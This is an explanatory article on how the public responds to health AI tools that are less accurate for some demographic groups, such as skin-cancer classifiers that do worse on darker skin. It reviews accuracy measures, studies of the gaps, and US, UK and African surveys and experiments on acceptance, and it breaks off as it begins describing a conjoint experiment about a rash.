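# How the public responds to health AI tools that are less accurate for some groups

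## What does it mean for a health AI tool to be less accurate for some groups?

Health AI tools are computer programs that diagnose, estimate risk or give medical advice. Some analyze photographs of moles or chest X-rays, others sort through patient records, and general chatbots answer medical questions. Many of them work better for some people than for others. For example, a program that detects skin cancer may catch most cancers on pale skin but a smaller share of those on dark skin. Researchers have described such tools to members of the public and asked whether they would still use them. Understanding the answers requires knowing what the gap in accuracy consists of, how large it is in practice, and what care people would get without the tool.

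The accuracy gap is the difference in a tool's accuracy between two demographic groups. A diagnostic tool can be inaccurate in two ways, by missing a disease that is present or by flagging one that is absent. Sensitivity is the share of people with a condition whom the tool correctly flags, and the false positive rate is the share of people without the condition whom it wrongly flags. A tool that flagged everybody would have perfect sensitivity but be useless, so researchers often also report a summary measure, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that the tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person with the condition than to a randomly chosen person without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

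### How an average hides a small group

In a hypothetical population, 9,000 people belong to group A and 1,000 to group B, and 1% of each group has cancer. That makes 90 cancers in A and 10 in B. The tool's sensitivity is 90% in A and 70% in B, so it finds 81 of the 90 cancers in A and 7 of the 10 in B, or 88 of 100 overall. The overall figure of 88% is close to A's result and far above B's because 90% of the cancers are in A. If the tool missed every cancer in B, it would still find 81 of 100, one more than doctors who find 80% in both groups.

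Whether the real 70% is harmful depends on the care people would get without the tool. They might see a doctor, wait a long time, or get no care.

| Who checks (invented figures) | Cancers missed in A (of 90) | Cancers missed in B (of 10) | Found in all (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool | 9 | 3 | 88 |
| Doctors who find 80% in both groups | 18 | 2 | 80 |
| Doctors who find 80% in A and 60% in B | 18 | 4 | 78 |

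Against the doctors who do equally well in both groups, the tool costs group B one missed cancer, while it spares group A nine. Against the doctors who find only 60% in B, the same tool with the same gap spares group B a cancer too. Nothing about the tool has changed between the two comparisons. (A clinic might also use the tool for A and keep the doctors for B, if it could tell the two groups apart reliably.)

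The example treats the 70% as known, but in practice someone has to estimate it. Ten cancers are very few to estimate it from, because detecting one more would raise the estimate by ten percentage points. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) point out in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* that the measured difference between the best-served and worst-served groups is above zero even when a model performs equally well for all groups, because each group's figure is based on a finite number of patients. A reported gap therefore needs a test of whether chance alone could have produced it.

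Their study also shows that a gap can arise in more than one way. An imaging model gives each picture a score and labels it positive above some threshold, usually the same one for everyone. If scores run lower in one group, for sick and healthy patients alike, the model may rank the sick above the healthy just as well in that group but miss more disease and raise fewer false alarms. Among patients under 40 at one US hospital, the chest X-ray models typically detected 50 of 100 findings in Hispanic or Latino patients and 70 of 100 in White patients, but they also raised 13 false alarms per 100 clear X-rays in Hispanic or Latino patients and 28 in White patients. Across all ages at that hospital, race differences in false alarms were statistically significant in 107 of 117 models, while differences in the share of findings detected were significant in none, so the evidence on missed findings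 is weaker. Still, "less accurate for group B" can mean more missed disease, more false alarms, or more of one and less of the other, and a patient might reasonably mind these differently.

### Skin image classifiers

People discuss the gap most often in dermatology. Researchers in that field usually sort patients by the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from type I (the palest skin) to type VI (the darkest). *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis* (Tjiu and Lu, 2025), a meta-analysis of six studies, found an AUROC of 0.89 on types I to III and 0.82 on types IV to VI, although its method allowed skin tone to be inferred from geography where a study had not recorded it. An earlier test by Daneshjou and colleagues in 2022 had worse results. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Applications on a Diverse Skin Image Set* (Shah and Agarwal, 2026)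 reports that the three algorithms in that test scored 0.64, 0.61 and 0.72 on the lightest skin and 0.55, 0.50 (no better than chance) and 0.57 on the darkest.

More recent measurements are less uniform. In *Disease Burden over Skin Tone*, Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues (2026) tested four models on the Diverse Dermatology Images, the 656 photographs that Daneshjou's group had used. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of a model's success rates on malignant and benign lesions, and found differences of 0.10 to 0.18 between the best and worst skin-tone groups. The worst group varied by model. A model trained on cancer images did worst on the lightest skin, while a general-purpose vision model did worst on the darkest. Each group had only 55 to 77 test images, and a best-minus-worst difference can never be negative, so these numbers do not establish a real disadvantage for any particular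 group.

Unfamiliar diseases reduced the cancer-trained model's accuracy far more than skin tone did. Its balanced accuracy fell from 0.62 on the kinds of lesion it had trained on to 0.21 on a collection dominated by other conditions, such as inflammations and infections. The skin-tone and disease tests used different tasks, so the sizes of the two effects are hard to compare exactly. Even so, when such a model misdiagnoses eczema in a dark-skinned patient, the error may be due as much to the unfamiliar disease as to the patient's skin tone.

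Some studies find no gap. Lotfinia and colleagues saw no significant difference by skin type in any of their eight main dermatology models, though with their sample, the test could have missed an AUROC gap of up to about 0.07 in a typical model. Frederickson, Adunyah and Wang (2026), in *Evaluation of GPT-5.2 for melanoma detection across skin tones*, tested OpenAI's December 2025 model on images of 460 lesions, 92 from each of five skin-tone groups, and found no systematic decline on darker skin. On magnified images alone, its sensitivity for malignant lesions was higher in the darkest group (79%) than in the lightest (48%), but it also raised more false alarms in the darkest group. Its overall accuracy at telling malignant from benign on those images was only 56%, which is too low for equal performance across groups to be very reassuring. The review *Exploring the Diagnostic Capability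 of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology* (2025) lists a test of the older GPT-4o that found significantly lower sensitivity for melanoma on darker skin. The two tests used different images, so one can't attribute the difference in results to the newer model.

Shah and Agarwal tested four consumer apps, including ChatGPT, on 102 images from the Diverse Dermatology Images dataset. The apps named the right condition for 25.0% of images of the lightest skin and 18.4% of images of the darkest. They detected 43% of cancers on the lightest skin, 56% on the middle types and 41% on the darkest, though these differences could be due to chance. Overall, the apps missed more than half of the cancers, a bigger problem that comparing skin tones alone would not show.

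Skin AI performs worse on darker skin often enough to take seriously, but the size of the gap depends on the model, the set of images and the measure used.

The usual explanation is the training data. In the image collection that *A Generative AI Approach for Reducing Skin Tone Bias* (2026) examined, the two darkest skin types made up 1,407 images, or 7.94%, and included 223 melanomas, compared with 2,937 among the lighter types. In an article republished by Columbia Gorge News, Mohamed Akrout, a computer engineer at the University of Tennessee, describes how his team trained a model on photographs of light-skinned patients and then digitally darkened the skin in the pictures. The model's ability to recognise the conditions dropped sharply, and because the condition in each photograph stayed the same, a different mix of diseases cannot explain the drop.

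Representative training data, meaning data whose mix of people matches the population the tool will serve, would not necessarily close the gap. Morales-Forero, Rueda and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Representativity*, trained five models on a standard collection in which darker skin accounts for about 5% of images. That share may well match the patients the collection came from, but it gives a model few examples of darker skin to learn from. On 167 images from Bogotá, all five models found a smaller share of the malignant lesions on darker skin than on lighter skin, and the lesions they called malignant were less often malignant on darker skin. Lotfinia and colleagues found that pretraining chest X-ray models on racially balanced data left the differences in false alarms roughly unchanged. A survey respondent who objects to unrepresentative training data is objecting to one possible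 cause of a gap, and has not said what she would do about a measured gap.

### An algorithm that predicted the wrong thing

The best-known American case is an algorithm that hospitals used to pick out patients with complex needs for extra help. It used health care costs to measure illness. Sicker people generally cost more, but spending also depends on access to care. Black patients had less access and so had lower costs at the same level of illness, which led the algorithm to underestimate how sick they were. Obermeyer and colleagues uncovered the problem in 2019. They calculated that a better measure of need would raise the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%, a figure that *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service* (2022) repeats. They later developed a corrected version of the algorithm. Their evidence came from one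 algorithm at one academic medical centre, as *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (2026) notes.

The checklist in *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* (2022) classifies this as "label bias" because the developers trained the model to predict a biased substitute for what they cared about. An auditor who checked only how well the algorithm predicted costs could have passed it. The gap appears once someone compares its scores with how ill the patients were. Measuring an accuracy gap therefore always requires deciding what counts as the right answer.

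### Doctors' own accuracy on darker skin

The worked example depended on how accurate doctors are in group B, and for skin disease there is some evidence on this. Groh, Badri and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*, showed images of 46 skin diseases to 389 dermatologists and 459 primary-care physicians from 39 countries. The doctors could offer up to three diagnoses for each image. Dermatologists included the right one 38% of the time and primary-care physicians 19% of the time, and both were about four percentage points less accurate on dark skin than on light. Among primary-care physicians who saw mostly white patients, the gap was seven points. Accuracy was low overall partly because the doctors had a single photograph and could not examine or question the patient.

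The doctors then saw suggestions from an AI system that was almost equally accurate across skin tones. For the eight main diseases, the share of leading diagnoses that were correct rose from 27% to 36% among dermatologists and from 13% to 22% among primary-care physicians. The primary-care physicians became more accurate on both light and dark skin, but the suggestions helped them less on dark skin, so the gap widened by five points. Whether this made things worse for dark-skinned patients depends on whether their diagnoses are compared with those made without the AI or with those of light-skinned patients.

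Other studies of doctors mostly show the same pattern, but with little certainty. Ding, Chin and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy in dermatology across skin tones*, reviewed 16 studies of physicians and medical students. Accuracy was lower on darker skin in 11 of them, higher in three and no different in two. The reviewers rated the certainty of this evidence as very low; only three of the studies looked at misdiagnosis in real clinics, and none took place where most patients have darker skin. According to the review *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* (2026), studies of dermoscopy, the examination of skin under magnification, rarely report sensitivity separately by skin type. For many tools, then, nobody can yet fill in the doctors' rows of the table above with real numbers. A doctor is also not always available as the alternative to a tool. Frederickson and colleagues cite a mean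 wait of 50 days for a new patient's dermatology appointment in the United States.

### Three kinds of survey evidence

Researchers have used three main methods to study how the public responds to health AI tools that are less accurate for some groups, and the results aren't directly comparable across methods.

A direct poll asks every respondent the same question, such as "Would you use a skin-check app that is less accurate for people with darker skin?", and reports the share who give each answer. It is the only one of the methods that simply counts how many people accept, refuse or hedge with answers like "it depends", "not sure" or "only if a doctor checks". If the question doesn't say what the alternative to the tool is, respondents have to imagine one, and two people who say no may have quite different alternatives in mind.

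In a vignette experiment, researchers randomly assign respondents to read different versions of a short scenario. Half might read that the tool finds 90% of cancers in everyone, and the other half that it finds 90% in group A and 70% in group B. Because the assignment is random, any difference in their answers larger than chance would produce is the effect of the different wording. The result applies only to the scenario as written.

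In a conjoint experiment, people choose between options, such as two diagnostic tools, whose features researchers vary at random. These features might include accuracy, cost, whether a doctor reviews the result, and whether the tool works equally well for all groups. From many such choices, researchers can estimate how much each feature matters. The usual measure is the average marginal component effect (AMCE), the average change in the probability that people choose an option when one feature changes from its baseline. Suppose respondents pick tools with equal accuracy across groups 56% of the time and tools with a 20-point gap 44% of the time. The AMCE of the gap is then minus 12 percentage points, which is a change in how often people choose a tool, not the share of people who would refuse it. If the task forces a choice between two tools, even someone who would never use either has to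 pick one, and that pick counts toward the average.

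## What do people think of health AI before they hear of an accuracy gap?

Some people would turn down a health AI tool even if it worked equally well for everyone. If 40% of respondents refuse a tool after hearing that it has an accuracy gap, the gap may explain most of those refusals or hardly any, depending on how many respondents would have refused anyway. Recent surveys in the United States and Britain give a rough idea of that number.

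### Comfort with AI in the United States

The Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 US adults from June 22 to 28, 2026, and asked how they would feel if their own doctor used AI for things like diagnoses and treatments. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports that 60% would be uncomfortable, 30% would be comfortable, and 10% were not sure.

Pew asked 11,004 adults a similar question in December 2022. Tyson, Pasquini and colleagues' *60% of Americans Would Be Uncomfortable With Provider Relying on AI* (2023) reports that the same share, 60%, were uncomfortable, while 39% were comfortable. Comfort was nine points lower in 2026, but the change in the question could account for the whole fall. The 2022 question described a provider who "relied on" AI, and the 2026 question described a doctor who "used" it. Nearly everyone also took a side in 2022, while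 a tenth of respondents in 2026 answered "not sure". A national poll by Ohio State University's medical center is better evidence of a decline. Health Policy Institute of Ohio's *Polls* (2026) reports that 52% of respondents to that poll were open to AI as part of their care in 2024, and 42% in 2026.

Unease about AI in general doesn't extend to every tool. In Pew's 2022 survey, 65% of adults said they would definitely or probably want AI used in their own skin cancer screening, and 55% expected it to make diagnoses more accurate, while 13% expected it to make them less accurate. Since 60% were uncomfortable with AI diagnosis in general, at least a quarter of adults must have held both views. But 67% did not want AI to help decide their pain medication after surgery, and 79% did not want a chatbot for mental health support. Reactions to a skin cancer tool with an accuracy gap should therefore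 be compared with opinions of skin cancer tools, which may be much more favorable than opinions of "AI in health care".

Support varied by task in the 2026 survey too. Yam and colleagues report that 78% of respondents were open to AI translating for a patient, most of them only if a human did a final review. But 46% wanted AI to have no part in insurance claim decisions, and only 5% would let it make those decisions alone.

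The groups that an AI tool might serve less well were not always the most uneasy. In 2026, 57% of Black adults were uncomfortable with their doctor using AI, compared with 59% of White adults and 64% of Hispanic adults (Pasquini, 2026, *Appendix*). Black adults were a little more likely than White adults to be unsure (13% against 9%). The differences by sex and age were larger. Among women, 65% were uncomfortable, compared with 54% of men, and adults under 30 were the most uncomfortable age group, at 68%. In 2022 the youngest adults had been among the most comfortable.

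Expectations about patients' health have also shifted within some groups. In 2026, 37% of adults expected AI to lead to better outcomes for patients and 36% expected worse, almost the same as in 2022. But over those four years, the share expecting worse outcomes rose from 29% to 45% among adults under 30, by 11 points among Hispanic adults and by 12 points among Black adults. Adults 65 and over became more optimistic. A survey from 2022 is therefore an unreliable guide to what Black or Hispanic Americans think now.

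### Two British surveys that disagree

From March 24 to 30, 2026, researchers at King's College London asked 2,093 UK adults whether they supported or opposed the National Health Service (NHS) using AI to help doctors and other professionals with clinical decisions, such as diagnosing illness or choosing treatments. 37% supported it, 38% opposed it, and 23% chose "neither support nor oppose" (*The use of AI in UK healthcare*, 2026). Strong opposition (15%) was almost twice as common as strong support (8%).

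The Health Foundation, a British charity, found more favorable views when it surveyed 8,000 members of the UK public aged 16 and over between July 30 and October 1, 2025. According to its report *Attitudes to technology and AI in health care* (2026), 54% supported using AI for patient care, such as diagnosing illness and recommending treatment, and 33% did not.

The middle option probably explains only part of the difference. People who lean slightly towards support may choose "neither" when it is offered, and 23% of the King's respondents chose it, whereas 13% of the Health Foundation's respondents took no side. But a middle option should also reduce opposition, and opposition was higher in the King's survey. Among respondents who took a side, 49% supported clinical AI in the King's survey and 62% in the Health Foundation's.

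The wording of the two questions doesn't obviously explain the rest of the difference. If anything, the King's question should have attracted more support, because it described AI as helping doctors. The surveys used different online panels about six months apart, and earlier questions in each survey may have affected people's answers. Support may also have fallen during those months, though the Health Foundation had found it at 54% in both 2024 and 2025. To measure how much an accuracy gap lowers support in Britain, a researcher would therefore need a comparison group from the same panel that answers the same question with no mention of the gap, rather than subtracting a new result from either figure.

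Many people in the King's survey were already worried about accuracy. Respondents were asked which feeling was closest to their own about the NHS using AI for clinical tasks, and 39% chose anxiety about whether it is safe and accurate, while 24% chose concern that it would make health care feel less human. For detecting skin cancer from photographs, 51% trusted a doctor more to get the right outcome, 17% trusted an AI system more, and 27% trusted both about the same. Fewer people trusted the doctor more when the question described the doctor as tired.

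People may be more comfortable with AI chatbots in consultations once they have experienced one. Among the 171 respondents who said that a doctor or other professional had used an AI chatbot in a consultation with them, 54% had been comfortable with it. Among the other respondents, 24% thought they would be. Patients who noticed and remembered the chatbot may differ from other patients in many ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that experience makes people comfortable. Still, it is a reason to be careful about predicting patients' reactions from how they imagine they would feel.

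### What people want in return for accepting AI

Support for health AI is much higher with human oversight, meaning that a clinician reviews the tool's output before it affects care. The Health Foundation described six uses of AI to respondents, telling half that staff would check the decisions and half that nobody was meant to check them. With checking, 50% were happy for an NHS AI tool to pick their medicine or treatment, and 35% were not. Support fell markedly without checking, most of all for diagnosis and treatment. This was a vignette experiment, so the drop is an effect of the checking. Answers to a question about an accuracy gap will probably also depend on whether respondents picture a doctor reviewing the result.

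The Health Foundation also made people choose which of two considerations was more important when using AI in health care:

| One consideration | Chose it | The other consideration | Chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lot of evidence that AI tools work | 72% | AI tools are available quickly | 28% |
| Strict rules and regulations | 71% | Encouraging companies to develop AI in the UK | 29% |
| A human checks the tool's outputs | 70% | People get test results as quickly as possible | 30% |
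| Tools are as accurate as possible | 50% | We can explain why tools produced their results | 50% |
| People get health advice as quickly as possible | 45% | People always get health advice from a person | 55% |

Most people put evidence and checks ahead of speed. They split evenly between accuracy and explanation, which is more surprising because patients might be expected to care most about getting the right diagnosis. None of the five choices covers differences between groups, so "as accurate as possible" could mean the highest average accuracy or the best result for the people the tool serves worst. Forced choices also make people look more decided than they are, because a respondent who slightly prefers human checks counts the same as one who would never accept AI without them.

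Proof of accuracy would persuade only some of the people who doubt health AI. The King's researchers asked people when they would be comfortable with AI making decisions about their care without a professional's review, and allowed several answers. Only 23% chose "once AI has been proven more accurate than healthcare professionals", and the same share chose proof that it was equally accurate. More people (36%) said a professional would always have to review the decisions. Their reluctance to rely on AI alone has little to do with its error rate, so closing an accuracy gap would not remove it.

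### Trust in the institutions that use AI

People may also doubt whoever chooses and runs the tool, which in the United States is often a health system (a network of hospitals and clinics). Nong and Platt (2025), in *Patients’ Trust in Health Systems to Use Artificial Intelligence*, showed adults across the country a 90-second video about what AI is and how it can be used in health care, then asked whether they trusted their own health system with it. Of 2,039 adults, 65.8% had low trust in their health system to use AI responsibly, and 57.7% had low trust in it to make sure that an AI tool would not harm them.

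People who trusted their health system more overall also had more confidence in how it would use AI, and those who had experienced discrimination in health care had less, according to a summary of the study in JUCM, an urgent care journal. These are correlations, and a bad experience might lower trust in the whole institution without changing anyone's view of the technology. But they suggest one reason people could react differently to news of an accuracy gap. A patient who trusts her hospital may assume that it has dealt with the gap or will tell her if it affects her, while a patient who has faced discrimination there may see the gap as further discrimination.

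### What people assume about AI and bias

Pew's 2022 survey also asked about racial bias in health care and how AI might affect it. Seventy percent of adults said that bias and unfair treatment based on patients' race or ethnicity was a major or minor problem in health and medicine. Pew asked this group what would happen to the problem if doctors and hospitals used AI more for things like diagnosis, and 51% expected it to get better, 15% expected it to get worse and 33% expected little change. Black adults in the group were less hopeful, with 40% expecting improvement and 25% expecting the problem to get worse, compared with 54% and 12% of White adults.

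Of the respondents who expected AI to reduce racial bias, 36% explained that AI is more neutral or consistent than people and has no human prejudice. Another 28% said that it is not biased toward a patient's characteristics, for instance because it would be blind to race. Biased designers or biased data were mentioned by 28% of those who expected no change and 28% of those who expected bias to get worse. Overall, about a third of the people who saw racial bias as a problem volunteered that AI is impartial, and about 13% volunteered that it inherits bias from people or data.

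However, an AI tool that isn't told a patient's race can still be less accurate for some racial groups. For example, a skin cancer classifier can miss more cancers on dark skin if few of its training images showed dark skin. People who think of bias as a doctor's attitude have little reason to expect this.

An even older and much smaller survey found a similar belief. In March 2021, Rojahn, Palu and colleagues (2023, *American public opinion on artificial intelligence in healthcare*) asked 203 users of a Google app whether they thought a human professional or an algorithm was more prone to "culturally biased decisions". Most chose the human, and the paper's test statistic suggests the share was about 70%. Respondents had to pick one or the other, and only 12% of them were 55 or older, although the researchers weighted the answers to match the population by age, sex and region.

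Both surveys predate the mass use of AI chatbots. The King's survey of March 2026 asked whether AI would make health care providers better or worse at treating people of all ethnicities fairly over the next ten years. In Britain, 35% said better, 39% said it would make no difference and 16% said worse. In 2022, Pew asked all of its respondents nearly the same question, without the ten-year limit, and 38% said better, 46% no difference and 15% worse. The surveys covered different countries, so they can't show a trend, but the British results give no sign that the public in 2026 regards AI as a threat to fair treatment. Britons aged 18 to 24 were warier, with 28% expecting less fair treatment.

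News that a tool is less accurate for one group may contradict what many people had assumed, most directly the idea that a machine treats everyone alike. They could still expect AI to make care fairer than it is now, because doctors are often less accurate on dark skin too. People who already suspected that AI learns from biased data will be less surprised, and in Pew's 2022 data, Black adults were more likely than White adults to be pessimistic about AI and bias.

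An accuracy gap may surprise people without changing whether they prefer a doctor or AI. In the survey by Rojahn and colleagues, 92.6% wanted a human to decide which emergency patients to treat first, and 87.9% wanted a human to decide when a patient should leave the hospital, even though most thought humans were more biased than AI. The researchers suggest that familiarity and the relationship with a doctor may outweigh the bias people expect from doctors. If believing that AI is less biased did so little to make people choose it, they might not be put off much by losing that belief.

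## Once told of the gap, how many would use the tool, hedge or refuse?

Very few researchers have told survey respondents that a health AI tool is less accurate for some groups and then asked whether they would use it. In the most direct survey, from five African countries, about a third of respondents reportedly would still use the tool, a third hedged and a third would refuse. But the actual question was slightly different, which makes the shares who would use or refuse the tool hard to interpret. Other researchers have asked which of several algorithms a hospital should deploy, or how accurate AI would have to be before patients would do without a doctor.

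### A survey in five African countries

For *Nteasee* (2024), Asiedu, Haykel and colleagues surveyed 672 adults in Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda and South Africa in November 2023. The survey described a hypothetical AI tool called Kasa that would give automated advice in response to people's health information or questions. Respondents rated how likely they were to use it, from "extremely unlikely" to "extremely likely". The next question reminded them of their answer and asked whether it would change if they learned that Kasa "performs less accurately for certain groups of people". They could answer no, yes or maybe.

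The researchers report that 33% would still use the tool, 35% might use it depending on the circumstances, and 31% would not use it at all. These shares presumably correspond to the answers "no", "maybe" and "yes", but the researchers' descriptions don't quite match those answers. Someone who was already unlikely to use Kasa and answered "no" was still unlikely to use it, while someone who had been extremely likely to use it and answered "yes" may have become only somewhat less keen.

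The difference could be large. Suppose 20 of every 100 respondents had been unlikely to use Kasa from the start, and all of them answered "no" because bad news about its accuracy gave them no reason to change their minds. Only 13 of the 33 who answered "no" would then be willing to use the tool. Refusals could range from 20 to 51, depending on how many of the 31 who answered "yes" would now refuse. Pairing each person's two answers would narrow that range.

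We therefore need a rule for sorting answers into three groups. People accept the tool if they would use it knowing of the gap, without adding a condition, and refuse it if they would not use it. Any answer in between, including "maybe", is a hedge. By this rule, the 35% hedged, however we read the question. We can't classify the other two shares without the earlier answers.

The question also left out most of what respondents needed to decide, including which group was affected, how large the gap was and what care people would get without Kasa. One respondent might have imagined a gap of two percentage points and another a gap of thirty. Respondents also had to guess whether the tool would be less accurate for them. Elsewhere in the survey, most did not expect an AI health tool to perform differently for them than for other people, so many may have assumed that the gap affected someone else.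 "Maybe" is a sensible answer to a question this vague, and some who gave it might have accepted or refused if they had known more.

The answers also do not represent the public of the five countries. The survey was online and in English, and respondents needed at least a secondary school diploma, an excellent command of written English and some awareness of AI. Nearly half were in their twenties, and 58% had a bachelor's degree. Google funded the study, and all its authors were current or former Google employees. The answers are three years old. Kasa was a tool for general health advice, and people might be stricter about one that decides whether a mole is cancer.

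### The effect of the news

Even with a perfectly clear question, the refusals would include people who would have turned the tool down anyway. A vignette experiment could separate them out by mentioning the gap to only a random half of respondents. The results might look like this:

| Answer (invented figures) | Not told of the gap | Told of the gap | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would use the tool | 45% | 25% | −20 points |
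| Hedged answer | 15% | 25% | +10 points |
| Would not use it | 40% | 50% | +10 points |

Half of people refused the tool once told of its accuracy gap, but the news raised refusals by only 10 percentage points. The other 40% of people would have refused anyway, because they had objections that closing the gap would not remove. The news also raised hedged answers by 10 points, so acceptance fell by 20 points in total, twice the rise in refusals.

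Asiedu and colleagues took the shortcut of asking people directly whether the news would change their answer. This partly separates the effect of the gap from earlier objections, since a person who already disliked Kasa could say that nothing had changed. But it relies on people knowing how they would have reacted, and the question itself can suggest that the news ought to change their mind. A random split avoids both problems but needs a fairly large sample. A survey needs about 390 people in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in refusals from 40% to 50% by the usual statistical standard. That is somewhat more than the whole sample from the five countries, and it would detect only the average effect. Measuring the effect among a minority that makes up a tenth of the population would mean recruiting many more of its members.

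### Choosing a tool for other people

Whether people would use a tool themselves is a different question from whether they think it should be offered. A woman with dark skin might avoid a skin cancer app herself but want it available in towns with no dermatologist. A man with pale skin might use the app and still think a public hospital should not adopt it.

Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019), in *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, asked a version of the second question. They described three algorithms for predicting the risk of skin cancer and asked which was morally "more desirable for deployment in real-world hospitals". They warned that errors could lead to unnecessary treatment or a shorter life. The algorithms differed in their accuracy for women and men. The last two columns below show the errors implied by the stated accuracy.

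| Algorithm | Accuracy for women | Accuracy for men | Errors per 1,000 women | Errors per 1,000 men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate overall | 89% | 99% | 110 | 10 |
| Small gap | 90% | 92% | 100 | 80 |
| No gap | 86% | 86% | 140 | 140 |

Participants also answered a similar question about algorithms that predicted how severe a patient's flu symptoms would be. They gave more weight to accuracy and less to equality for skin cancer than for flu. This result only compares the two diseases, so we can't infer from it how many people would deploy a skin cancer tool with a ten-point gap.

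The choice is also a weaker test of fairness than it appears, because the algorithm with no gap is worse for everyone, women included, than the most accurate one, which has the largest gap. So someone who picks the most accurate algorithm over the equal one is not sacrificing women to help men. The real trade-off in the table is between the most accurate algorithm and the middle one, which makes only 10 fewer errors per 1,000 women but 70 more per 1,000 men. A participant who cared only about women would choose the middle one.

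Participants couldn't hedge or say that the hospital should use none of the three algorithms and keep relying on doctors. Choosing either of the first two meant accepting some gap, but people who chose the third might still accept a tool with a gap if no equal tool were available. The researchers acknowledge that participants had no personal stake in the outcome, and they suggest that future studies also describe the accuracy and bias of human decisions. The participants were paid workers recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and were younger and more liberal than the US population.

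Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, described cancer prediction systems that were more accurate for one race than another, for example 88% against 78%. This is closer to the usual form of the problem, but they asked how fair the systems were, not whether people would use them, and a person can call a system unfair and still want to use it.

Clinicians have to make this choice for their patients. Asiedu and colleagues recruited 50 experts for interviews and asked the clinicians among them to imagine diagnostic software from another country, such as the United States, that performed excellently but had three known limitations. It worked best with patients' past health records, its developers had used images from a different type of scanner, and it performed worse for African Americans. Nine clinicians said the worse performance for African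 Americans would affect their decision most, and four chose the need for past records. Most thought their own patients were demographically and genetically similar to African Americans.

Even so, most of the doctors would have tested the software for their own purposes first or limited it to more general uses, rather than reject it outright. One doctor in Ghana would have kept it away from critical cases and used it where a misdiagnosis would do less harm. These hedged answers are much more informative than "maybe" because they describe the conditions under which the doctors would use the software. Patients using an app at home can't test it on people like themselves, and may have no doctor to consult.

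The interview guide then asked clinicians whether their answers would change if the model were 70% accurate for one ethnic group in their country and 90% accurate for everyone else. A public survey could use almost the same wording, as long as it also told respondents which group they were in and what would happen if they refused the tool.

### How accurate must AI be to replace a dermatologist?

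Dermatology patients are among the people most likely to encounter a tool with an accuracy gap. The review *Patient Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Telemedicine in Dermatology* reports that patients were concerned about poor training data and thought clinicians would still need to interpret AI results. In *Patient perceptions of artificial intelligence integration in dermatology*, patients were less confident that AI would work equally well across skin tones than they were about telemedicine. These findings don't show what patients would do if a clinic confirmed their suspicions with a measured accuracy gap.

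Another approach is to ask how much accuracy people demand. *Assessment of patient perceptions of artificial intelligence use in dermatology* (Wu, Ngo and Thomas, 2024) surveyed 141 patients at a dermatology clinic in Dallas between June and September 2023. The survey described a program that lists possible diagnoses from a patient's own photograph of a rash or lesion. Patients then gave the accuracy, from 0 to 100%, that AI would need for them to be comfortable seeing only the AI for a diagnosis. They answered three times, each time assuming a different accuracy for dermatologists.

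| Assumed accuracy of dermatologists | Average accuracy required of AI alone | Dermatologists' errors per 100 patients | Errors allowed to AI per 100 patients | Answered "N/A" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 86.8% | 30 | 13.2 | 14.9% |
| 80% | 93.2% | 20 | 6.8 | 14.9% |
| 90% | 98.8% | 10 | 1.2 | 17.7% |

On average, patients wanted AI to be about 13 percentage points more accurate than a dermatologist. The margin they required shrank as dermatologists' accuracy rose, but only because accuracy can't exceed 100%. Patients became stricter about errors, allowing AI a little under half as many as a dermatologist who is right 70% of the time, but only about an eighth as many as one who is right 90% of the time.

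The researchers interpreted "N/A" as unwillingness to see AI alone at any level of accuracy. If they are right, about one patient in seven would have refused even a perfect tool. In a survey about an accuracy gap, these people would count as refusing a less accurate tool, although the gap was not their reason.

None of the questions mentioned a difference between groups, but the answers show how a gap could matter. Suppose a tool is 95% accurate on light skin and 88% on dark skin, and nine in ten patients at a clinic have light skin. Its overall accuracy is 94.3%. If dermatologists are 80% accurate for everyone, the tool meets the average requirement of 93.2% overall and on light skin, but falls more than five points short on dark skin. A dark-skinned patient who heard only the overall figure might therefore agree to a tool that she would have turned down had she known its accuracy on dark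 skin.

If dermatologists are also less accurate on dark skin, at 70%, the requirement for dark-skinned patients drops to 86.8%, and the same tool passes for both groups. But most patients can't find out how accurate doctors are for people like them, so they can't adjust their demands to match.

Patients' answers also varied widely around the averages. When dermatologists were assumed to be 80% accurate, the standard deviation of patients' requirements was 6.9 points, so some patients would probably accept 88% and others would reject 95%. Many may have been guessing, since people rarely have to put a number on the accuracy they expect from a doctor. The survey also didn't distinguish missed cancers from false alarms, and patients might tolerate far more false alarms.

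The thresholds come from educated patients who were already at a specialist clinic, where refusing AI did not mean going without care. Someone facing a wait of several months might accept a less accurate tool. The thresholds also apply only to AI working alone. In the same survey, 68% of patients preferred a diagnosis from a dermatologist working with AI to one from a dermatologist alone, so a tool that is too inaccurate to replace the doctor for some patients might still be welcome as an assistant.

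## Does information about bias change what people choose?

Most researchers who ask about bias tell respondents about a possible cause of an accuracy gap, such as skewed training data, or promise them that a tool is unbiased, rather than stating the gap itself. Two large US experiments randomly varied this kind of information. In the newer one, people were more likely to choose AI if told it was trained on representative data, but being told the data were skewed made them no less likely to choose it than being told nothing about the data. In the older one, a promise that the AI had no racial bias had little or no effect.

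### A conjoint experiment about a rash

Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026), in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 3,000 US adults between December 11, 2024 and January 1, 2025. They asked respondents to imagine a worrying rash that might be dry skin, psoriasis or scabies. At a nearby medical facility, a staff member would direct them to a booth that photographed the rash, and an AI model would give an initial diagnosis. The researchers wanted a simple case with moderate risk. They also knew that skin AI can be less accurate on some skin tones, which gives patients a reason to care about training data, but the scenario didn't mention the difference in accuracy.

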